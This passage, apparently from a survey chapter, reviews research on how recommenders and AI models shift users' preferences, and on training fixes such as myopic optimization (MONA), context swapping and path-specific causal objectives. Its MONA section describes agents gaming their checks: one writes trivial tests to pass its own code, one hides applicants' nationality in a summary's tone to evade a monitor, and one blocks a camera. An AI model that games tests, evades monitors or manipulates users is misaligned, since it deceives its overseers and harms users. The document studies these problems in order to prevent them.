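The user model ranks the two recommenders correctly but estimates the unpenalized one's total at more than twice its true value. Nearly all of the error is in the natural-preference score, while the engagement estimate is almost exact. A firm that checked its user model against real engagement would therefore have found nothing wrong. The firm can't check the natural-preference score in the same way, because nobody observes how a particular user's preferences would have developed with a different feed.

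The estimates for the penalized recommender are close to the truth, so it doesn't seem to have exploited errors in the model. But this was a weak test of whether stronger optimization would exploit them. The recommenders chose among only six kinds of feed, and each training run took under half an hour on a laptop. The data were also unusually helpful, since half the trajectories came from a policy that showed the random feed 80% of the time. Few real platforms have such data, and without it the network would have to extrapolate much further to estimate the natural baseline.

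Language models could replace the learned network as simulated users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such agents scrolled through recommendations consisting only of action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. People also tend to like what they see repeatedly, but this similarity doesn't show that the agents would predict how much a particular person's preferences would change. The paper calls for more validation.

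Another way to reduce the mismatch is to train people to state their preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that the algorithm learned reward functions closer to the intended ones when participants had been trained this way. Such training may suit paid raters, who can follow instructions. It would be an odd basis for a penalty on influence, because the developer would be influencing how users express their preferences in order to measure whether the system influences them.

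### Judging a method by its own metric

The sum in the results table is also what the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize. Its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that the sum measures what matters to users.

Comparing the two recommenders trained without a penalty avoids this circularity. Both the scores and the plots of users' preferences show that reinforcement learning shifted those preferences further. However, the researchers judged by eye which shifts looked undesirable, and they acknowledge choosing a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. A more convincing test would use an outcome left out of training, such as whether users are happy, months later, with how their tastes have changed.

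### Rewarding stationary preferences

A designer could instead reward the recommender directly for leaving preferences where they started. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyze this objective mathematically. In their model, a user's preferences p_t and each item q are directions of length 1, and a recommendation changes the preferences to

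p_t + η (p_t · q) q,

rescaled to length 1. The user moves toward items they like and away from items they dislike, at a speed set by η.

Under these assumptions, a recommender can get high engagement while knowing very little about the user. If an item is 60 degrees away from the user's preferences, engagement starts at 0.5. With η = 0.1, showing the item 20 times in a row raises engagement to 0.97, because the user comes to like it more. This works with any item that the user likes even slightly at the start.

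Dean and Morgenstern replace engagement with p_t · p₀, the agreement between current and initial preferences. The obvious policy is to keep showing the item closest to the initial preferences, but they prove that this fails unless the match is exact, because the user drifts toward the item. A random mixture of items can do much better. If a catalogue has one item 30 degrees to the left of the user's preferences and another 30 degrees to the right, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average. In general, the recommender chooses probabilities αᵢ for which p₀ is the leading eigenvector of

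Σᵢ αᵢ qᵢ qᵢᵀ,

which is the direction in which the mixture pulls most strongly. With the two items, this works as long as each is less than 45 degrees from the user.

The two-item catalogue also shows a weakness in the penalized objective of Carroll and colleagues. Suppose the user's tastes would not change without the recommender, so both baselines equal the initial preferences. Once preferences have settled, the scores per step are as follows:

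| Policy | Change in preferences | Engagement | Each baseline score | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same item | 30 degrees | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2.73 |
| Both items at random | about 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.60 |

The penalized objective gives a higher score to the policy that shifts the user's preferences. Increasing the weights on the baseline scores doesn't change this, because those scores are equal for the two policies and the ranking depends only on engagement. An objective that measured the change in preferences directly would rank the mixture higher.

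The stationarity objective requires the recommender to know the user's initial preferences and have a varied enough catalogue, and the proof assumes that users become less impressionable over time. Dean and Morgenstern show that a user's choices can in principle reveal the initial preferences, but they leave the case of noisy observations open. They also assume that only recommendations change users' preferences. If preferences change for other reasons, the objective rewards the recommender for interfering with those changes, as does any objective that uses the starting state as its baseline.

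### Penalizing harm instead of change

An objective can avoid the need for a baseline by penalizing particular results of influence. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a platform that never recommends harmful content, although its users can find such content elsewhere. The recommender maximizes

c − λ × (probability of harm),

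where c is the probability that the user clicks on a recommendation. A user who doesn't click looks for something independently, and a share h of what such users choose is harmful. The probability of harm is then (1 − c)h, and the objective becomes

(1 + λh)c − λh.

If preferences are fixed, h is a constant, and the best policy is to maximize clicks whatever the value of λ. A firm could then add a large harm penalty to its objective and still make the same recommendations.

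The penalty has an effect only if the objective accounts for how recommendations change h. In the model, users' preferences move toward what they consume, while an inherent taste pulls them back, until they settle. Chee and colleagues measure clicks and harm at that point. A natural method for optimizing this objective finds the best recommendations for the user's present preferences, works out where preferences will then settle, and repeats. Each round treats preferences as fixed when choosing recommendations, so λ again has no effect, and the researchers prove that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one. Repeated retraining can fail in a similar way, by settling on a stable model with poor results. Chee and colleagues instead use gradients that include how recommendations affect where preferences settle.

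They tested it with tastes estimated from real film ratings, for 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". They calculated changes in users' tastes with the formula rather than estimating them from data. The table gives click and harm probabilities for three of the genres, with λ = 100.

| Method | Action: clicks, harm | Sci-fi: clicks, harm | Fantasy: clicks, harm |
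|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for changing preferences | 81.0%, 5.5% | 81.2%, 3.7% | 64.9%, 3.4% |
| Alternates between the two steps | 77.4%, 7.0% | 74.2%, 5.5% | 66.2%, 3.4% |
| Treats preferences as fixed | 77.8%, 7.1% | 74.9%, 5.4% | 60.3%, 4.0% |
| Recommends at random | 48.7%, 16.2% | 38.5%, 12.9% | 22.3%, 8.2% |

In action and science fiction, accounting for changing preferences increased clicks and reduced harm, while in fantasy it made almost no difference compared with the alternating method. When the method succeeds, it does so by deliberately moving users toward films that they will come to click on and that have little in common with the harmful ones. Many designers would accept this for content that almost everyone agrees is harmful. But somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and the objective doesn't protect any other tastes or opinions. If a political news service used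 it without labeling any articles as harmful, its recommender would maximize clicks at whatever preferences its users ended up with.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a penalty based on how preferences would naturally develop targets the wrong thing. Some people want a recommender to change their tastes. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A penalty on unnatural shifts would discourage a recipe service from helping him, and would apply equally to a change he would resent.

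A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Somebody who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and clicks alone can't distinguish it from an ordinary one. Ashton and Franklin add that people care about how their preferences change as well as what they become. Someone might be happy to develop an interest in opera by reading about it, but not because an app quietly adjusted their playlist. Ashton and Franklin conclude that no causal analysis of what the recommender did can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about the user's meta-preferences.

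The argument is strong against any rule that uses only ordinary preferences and a baseline, because such a rule can't distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise. It gives less guidance on what to build. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before showing something that would change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. The recommender would have to predict the change, which requires the same kind of user model as the penalty. They also suggest showing users what the system has inferred about them, so that somebody classed as a fan of 1970s musicals can correct it. This is easier because it requires no forecast.

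Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change the user's preferences with apparent permission. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sketch how training might use meta-preferences as constraints. The system maximizes its estimate of a person's well-being, but only with policies that keep several measures within set limits. One measure is the conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another is how much the person, looking back at the end, would have preferred things to go differently. Alone, this second measure would allow manipulation that left the person satisfied with it. A further constraint limits how far preferences may diverge from how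 they would develop under a baseline policy, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. The proposal leaves the measures and limits mostly unspecified, and nobody has yet trained a system with it.

### Measurements on real users

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have started to measure how language-model assistants change real people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

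Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found the experience less judgmental than they had expected, rather than from the chatbot's influence. Based on the group sizes implied by the paper's statistics, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted AI beforehand. After the conversations, the AI group's preference had shifted by about two percentage points and the human group's by 17.

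Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences about whom to talk to on personal matters shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Because everyone in the study used ChatGPT, it compares kinds of use and can't show how people would have changed without it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with a control group that used no AI system. For three weeks, the other participants discussed personal situations every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging system. The control group provides a measured no-system baseline in place of a simulated one.

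Scoring by initial preferences can also go wrong with assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed users for a month. In the first conversation, a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user was 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it, but the advantage shrank over later sessions. The paper concludes that the short-term preferences typically used for training overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior in the long run. An initial-preference score would have the same fault, because it would keep rewarding the chatbot for an appeal that had faded.

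It is less clear whether ordinary training already rewards unwelcome influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests whether a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training, favors answers that could weaken users' own judgment. For example, if a user asks the assistant to make a value judgment for them, such an answer would simply make it, while a better one might ask about the user's values. The researchers generated several answers to each request and kept the one with the highest score. That answer was sometimes disempowering even when others were available, but the preference model had no strong tendency to favor disempowering answers. The researchers recommend making users' empowerment an explicit part of the training signal, since ratings of momentary satisfaction may not capture it.

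None of these experiments trained an assistant with a penalty on preference shifts. A direct test would randomly assign real users to a system trained with the penalty, one trained without it, or no system, and ask all three groups months later what they now want and whether they are glad to want it.

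## Cutting off later gains with short horizons and context swapping

Myopic training scores each output only on its immediate result, so a predictor gets no credit for influence that improves its later results. It doesn't require the baseline that a penalty on influence needs, or the model of the user that a penalty on preference shifts also needs.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the expected value of

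r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the present reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Setting γ to zero leaves only r₀. Suppose a news recommender could show a reader a dull article today that would make the reader's clicks easier to predict next month. Under myopic training, the article costs the recommender a click and earns it nothing.

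This works only if the benefit of influence arrives after the score. In the drug example, patients react to the forecast before it is scored, so a forecaster with the shortest possible horizon still gains by exaggerating.

### What changes with the horizon

The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count in training. Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify three ways the horizon affects influence, not all of which are reasons to keep it short.

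A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because it adds slower plans and leaves the quicker ones available. If it takes at least twenty articles to change a reader's mind, training with a ten-article horizon can't find the whole plan.

A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because influence often starts with a loss. Showing Bob the first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points, and doing so produces a net gain only if the horizon is at least three steps.

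Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person whose preferences can change once, irreversibly. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without causing it. A system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will then cause the change if its horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in causing the change is fixed while the gain keeps accumulating. If causing the change loses 100 points and raises the average reward by 0.1 points per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

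But a short horizon can hide the harms of influence as well as its benefits. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a better response than ordinary news today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the service. In the following illustration, which uses invented values, clickbait always leaves the reader disillusioned at the next step, and one step of ordinary news restores their trust.

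| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a trusting reader | 5 | 8 |
| Value to a disillusioned reader | 1 | 2 |

With a horizon of one step, the recommender always chooses clickbait because clickbait scores higher with both kinds of reader. Over ten steps it scores 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points, while ordinary news would have scored 50. A horizon of two steps is enough to prevent this. Showing a trusting reader clickbait twice scores 10, while ordinary news followed by clickbait scores 13, so the recommender starts with ordinary news. If it replans at every step, it chooses ordinary news every time.

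Here the shortest horizon causes the harm. The reader's loss of trust lowers the recommender's later reward, but training does not count that loss. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence, because a given kind of influence can show any combination of the three effects.

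### Getting foresight from an overseer

A myopic system needs some other source of foresight if it is to avoid mistakes like clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get it from an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favors the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval,

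where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Applied to the news recommender, an editor who expected clickbait to cost the service its readers' trust would give it low approval. Training would discourage the clickbait without waiting to see whether trust fell.

The approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to, or later rewards would return to the objective through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval is based only on foresight, the agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for that action, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control those too.

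MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. This includes some cases of auto-induced shift, where an agent uses one step to make the next one easier. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited earlier actions with later rewards.

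In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its code passed these tests but did badly on a separate, high-quality set. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests. Both agents tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. The result held over ten runs of each method.

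The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They suspect this subtly affected what it explored and learned.

The second task was to judge invented loan applications. The agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time.

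With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. One application came from a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary called the debt-to-income ratio very low when the applicant was Welsh, but stressed how little disposable income the applicant had when the researchers changed only the nationality, to English. The monitor penalized almost none of this, yet the agent made better decisions than is possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without that information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

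The third environment was a gridworld in which the agent earned one point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

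Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting decision to score the summary. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. A prediction market could cause the same problem without observing any outcome. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and raise the approval without the overseer knowing why.

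These experiments are good evidence that the horizon caused the difference in results, since nothing else differed between the methods. They are weaker evidence about long interactions with people, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the researchers designed all three environments to allow a particular hack. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried several ways of colluding but did not settle on any, so the game couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

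MONA does not help when a single action is enough to get the undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and the exaggerated drug forecast is another. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A myopic agent may still start a longer hack by accident, because the first step happens to score well by itself.

Relying on an overseer's foresight can also reduce performance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the program's moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought had limited consequences. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

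### How selection restores the long horizon

A training process can reward long-term effects even when its training objective is myopic. Suppose a firm trains several recommenders to predict the next click, then keeps whichever one got the most clicks over the month. A recommender that happened to make its readers more predictable in the first week would have an advantage for the remaining three weeks. The firm would then be more likely to keep it, even though no individual update rewarded it for changing its readers.

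Population-based training automatically copies successful learners over unsuccessful ones, and it caused ordinary learners to fail both of Krueger and colleagues' unit tests. Lowering the discount factor can't prevent these failures, because it was already zero in the reinforcement learning test. The remaining option is to change which learner's influence each learner benefits from.

Context swapping does this by training N learners in N copies of the environment and moving every learner to a different copy at each step. If the learners and environments have numbers from 0 to N − 1, learner i at step t is in environment

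j = (i + t) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With four learners, the rotation looks like this:

| Step | Learner 0 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | environment 0 | environment 1 | environment 2 | environment 3 |
| 1 | environment 1 | environment 2 | environment 3 | environment 0 |
| 2 | environment 2 | environment 3 | environment 0 | environment 1 |
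| 3 | environment 3 | environment 0 | environment 1 | environment 2 |
| 4 | environment 0 | environment 1 | environment 2 | environment 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma test, an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and adds a full point to the next reward in the same environment. If learner 1 cooperates at step 0, learner 0 collects that point at step 1. Selection depends on how learners compare with each other, so learner 1 falls behind both because it lost half a point and because learner 0 gained a full one.

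Learner 1 returns to environment 1 at step 4. If selection happened only every eight steps, the learner would visit each environment twice in that time and could benefit from its own earlier actions. Krueger and colleagues call for more learners than steps between selections, so that each learner visits each environment at most once before selection. They also assume that the copies don't affect each other.

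A firm has no copies of its readers, so it would have to divide them into groups and rotate its recommenders among the groups. Readers in different groups would still talk to each other, as Twitter's users did when the company compared ranked and chronological feeds. One recommender's influence could then spread to groups it had not yet served, including the one it would serve next.

### Results in the unit tests

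In both unit tests, context swapping brought exploitation close to the level seen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues found that it also worked when the outer loop used REINFORCE instead of population-based training. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time.

The exceptions came from small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, so the condition of having more than one learner is not sufficient to prevent cooperation.

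One possible explanation is that the rotation never changes the order of the learners. Learner 0 always enters the environment that learner 1 has just left. In a small population, frequent copying could easily give neighbors the same policy, so cooperators would tend to follow cooperators. Selection could then favor cooperation through the same kind of correlation as in the Q-learning runs, even though no agent was rewarded for its own previous move.

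### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation of a news service, in which influence lasts longer and takes more than one form. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and interests, which determine what they click on.

At each step, the simulation draws a visitor. The chance that the visitor is of type x is

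e^(loyalty of x) ÷ (sum of e^(loyalty) over all ten types).

The recommender, a small neural network, sees the visitor's type and estimates the chance of a click on each type of article. It draws an article from those estimates and puts it at the top of the page. The visitor then clicks on something according to their interests, and the recommender learns from the click. Finally, the article at the top changes the visitor's type in two ways:

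new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the article,

new interest in the article = old interest + 0.003.

The simulation then rescales that type's interests so that their squares add up to one, so a growing interest in one subject reduces the others. The loyalty rule represents people returning to a service that shows them what they like. The interest rule represents the finding that people tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before.

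Small changes in loyalty add up quickly. Suppose all ten types start equally loyal, and one has the maximum interest of 1 in the article it sees. Each visit adds 0.03 to its loyalty. After 167 visits its loyalty is 5 points higher, and if the others' loyalty hasn't changed, it makes up about 94% of visitors. In the simulation, the audience typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps, with or without population-based training. That makes prediction easier, because the recommender has to learn only one group's habits.

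Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the service, and repeated this 20 times. In one of the two conditions they compared, they replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made both the audience and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall.

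More accurate recommenders might change their users more even without an incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed. The pattern held in other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

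The simulation shows that selection can speed up such changes, but not how large they would be on a real news service, because the researchers wrote the rules that make users change. Those rules also leave out anything that might counteract the recommender, such as loyalty and interests fading with time or users hearing about a subject from someone else.

### Why swapping failed there

Context swapping did not help in the news service simulation. Combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. The simulation had 20 recommenders and ten steps between selections, so it easily met Krueger and colleagues' condition.

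Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reran the simulation with 100 random seeds, making ten recommendations per step to save computing time. Swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end. The researchers attribute both effects to the recommenders' accuracy. Changing audiences at every step slowed learning, and an inaccurate recommender shows each user a wider mix of articles. But training on many audiences also kept the recommenders from overfitting to one, so they eventually became more accurate. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same few subjects, and in this simulation people become more interested in whatever they see.

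The drift is therefore a poor measure of whether swapping removed the incentive. Even random recommendations caused some drift, although a random recommender has no incentives. Swapping could have weakened the incentive to change people while producing recommenders that changed them more as a side effect. In the same simulation, the path-specific objectives described in the next section did reduce the drift, though not to zero.

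Farquhar and colleagues (2022) also note that swapping doesn't fully remove the incentive, partly because learners return to the same environments. With 20 environments and 2,000 steps, each learner visits every environment 100 times. This doesn't matter in the unit tests, where a move affects only the next reward and the learner returns long after that. In the news service, a change in an audience's interests persists, so the recommender that caused it benefits when it returns. It receives only about one-twentieth of the later benefit, so swapping leaves a weaker incentive. Having more learners than steps between selections protects against influence only if the influence also fades before the learner returns.

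The other reason is that the copies diverge. All 20 audiences start out the same, but random differences in who visits and what they see accumulate. Users of one type may come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another. The recommender's only input is the user's type, which doesn't indicate which of these the user prefers, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. Krueger and colleagues also explain the failure this way, and they consider swapping unsuitable for environments that diverge.

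Divergence also undermines the comparison that swapping depends on. Ideally, a designer would remove a recommender's credit for its own influence by scoring it on the audience as it would have been without that influence. A copy of the audience that was identical one step ago is a good substitute, but a copy with 500 steps of separate history is not, because it has become a different audience.

Fixing both problems at once is hard. Adding copies would lengthen the gaps between visits, but would also give each recommender a wider range of audiences to learn. In a simulation, a designer could stop the divergence by regularly resetting every copy to the same state, but nobody can reset people's interests. A firm that tried to make its groups of readers alike again would have to influence them.

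### Whether rotation counts as varied training

Rotating learners also changes how varied their training is, which may affect the strategies they learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A model that works out what its grader rewards may be able to use this ability in many tasks. If rotation counted as varied training, it might discourage influence that depends on staying in one place but encourage a more general kind.

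Neither work is about context swapping, so applying the hypothesis here is an inference. It probably has little bearing on copies that are nearly identical. In the toy model, learning carries over more between environments that are more similar. Variety favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. But task-specific skills carry over completely between identical copies. Twenty identical news services are therefore equivalent to one with more data, and rotating a recommender among them shouldn't favor general strategies any more than leaving it in place.

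The hypothesis becomes more relevant once the copies diverge. Knowing that a certain type of user likes sport then helps in some copies and misleads in others, while a sensational headline might attract clicks in all of them. A recommender that relied on such headlines would get its reward in the same step, so rotation wouldn't remove that reward. Divergence might therefore shift learners from slow influence on particular audiences to quick influence that works on almost anyone. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the news simulation couldn't show it because its articles differ only in subject.

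Influence could spread through a rotating population even when the copies are identical. In a small experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that the reward formula ignored still became more common when it tended to accompany well-rewarded actions. Similarly, if learners that influence people tend to follow others that do the same, they will get higher scores because earlier learners have already made their environments easier to predict. Shuffling the learners at random, instead of keeping them in a fixed order, should weaken this association, but it wouldn't stop influence that raises a learner's score within a single step.

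## Leaving effects on protected variables out of the objective

Short horizons and context swapping withhold credit for all of an action's later results. A news recommender trained with a short horizon gains nothing by changing its readers' opinions, but it also gains nothing by serving them so well that they come back. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths, so it can reward the recommender for keeping readers but not for changing their opinions. To use one, a designer needs a causal model of how the relevant variables affect one another.

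### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw this map as a causal influence diagram. Its nodes are the agent's decisions, the utilities that training maximizes, and all the other variables that matter. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. For a recommender, the important arrows are

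posts shown → clicks,

posts shown → reader's later opinions → clicks,

reader's original opinions → reader's later opinions.

In the diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. The reader's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because the recommender can't change what the reader thought beforehand. An older definition counted any variable the agent would benefit from changing. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so.

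Everitt and colleagues call the narrower kind an instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive exists if changing the first copy would change the agent's expected utility. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d with

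E[utility, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[utility].

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this approach, illustrates the definition with a recommender that picks a series of five posts. At each link, the reader either clicks through to the next post or leaves. Readers click a link about cats half the time. They click a first link about pandas only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads a panda post then clicks every later panda link.

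| Series | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions about pandas didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks chooses pandas. If it showed the panda posts but the reader's opinions were what they would have been after cat posts, expected clicks would fall from 2.00 to 0.66. Because of this difference, the recommender has an incentive to control the reader's opinions. A recommender that maximized the value in the right-hand column would choose cats.

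Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can be better than this one. The incentive can exist only if there is a path, and whenever there is a path, some numbers would produce the incentive, though the actual ones might not. For example, if reading about pandas raised later clicks only to 45%, cats would still be the better choice and the incentive would disappear, with no change to the diagram. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is.

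### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues (2022) use the test to design objectives. They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm).

A reader's political beliefs are a likely example of a protected variable. Ranking them from better to worse may be unethical, and even if a good ranking exists, people may not trust a recommender's designers to write it. Other variables may be protected for different reasons. The law may forbid a trading system from aiming for a particular market price. A penalty for altering the reward mechanism is unenforceable, because an agent that has altered the mechanism no longer receives the penalty. Sometimes designers want to divide responsibilities, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

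Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward formula doesn't protect it. A recommender rewarded for clicks still gains by changing users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. To remove this incentive, the designer has to exclude from the reward any effect on clicks that comes through changed opinions.

Cutting the path makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which for Farquhar and colleagues means that side effects are unlikely to harm it. (Stability here is a property of the state, unlike performative stability, which describes a model that retraining leaves unchanged.) They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a hammer.

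They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions, but they offer no measurements to support this hypothesis. Some behavior can always harm a manipulable state, so its stability depends on how a system is likely to behave. One bad example proves that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable.

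### Building the objective

Write Z for the delicate variables. To score a possible action a, the designer first chooses a default action ā, along with a policy for the steps that follow. The next task is to estimate how the delicate variables would develop after the default action, written Z_ā. The score of a is then

U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward if a had its usual effects on everything else while the delicate variables developed as they would have after ā. In the panda example, this is the right-hand column, with cat posts as the default.

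The agent takes the action with the highest score. At the next step, it repeats the calculation from the actual state of the world, including any change in the delicate variables. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is the score of a minus the score of the default. The default's score is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate variables.

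| Version | Values used for the delicate variables | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would follow from a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Those that a rule predicts from the present state | The designer knows how the variables usually change |
| Fixed value | Their value at the start | They would change little by themselves |

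They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. If the designer instead used the values that result from the agent's own policy, the objective would be the ordinary one and the incentive would remain. In every version, the values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because the action would then affect the objective through them.

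If the baseline is wrong, a penalty rewards the recommender for moving people to it, but a path-specific objective does not. Suppose a reader would naturally spend 30% of their reading on politics, but the designer estimates 25%. A path-specific objective rewards the recommender for choosing articles that would suit a 25% reader, not for changing the real reader's interests to match. The articles will suit the reader less well, and they may still shift the reader's interests a little, but only as a side effect.

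Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, draws the same contrast with diagrams. A penalty adds an arrow from the protected variable to the objective, which creates an incentive to control that variable to keep it near the baseline. Designers sometimes want this incentive. Carey suggests that if political content creators are drawing users into extremism, a penalty would give the recommender an incentive to counteract their influence, whereas a path-specific objective would not.

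For a forecaster, the choice of default also determines whether the forecast is true. In the road example, the road is clear on 70% of days without a forecast, and the protected variable is the drivers' reaction. If the default is to publish nothing, the best-scoring forecast is 70%, but publishing it attracts drivers and the road is then clear on only 58% of days. If the default is to repeat the last forecast, each new forecast is scored against the traffic that the last one produced. The forecasts settle at the performatively stable value of 60.8%, which is true but keeps the share of clear days more than nine percentage points below what it would be without a forecast. The forecaster has no reason to steer drivers under either default, but neither makes the forecast both accurate and harmless.

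### An example with a blocked path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns only a small reward. The short route is quick, but a person is standing in it, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
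| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Reward 0 |

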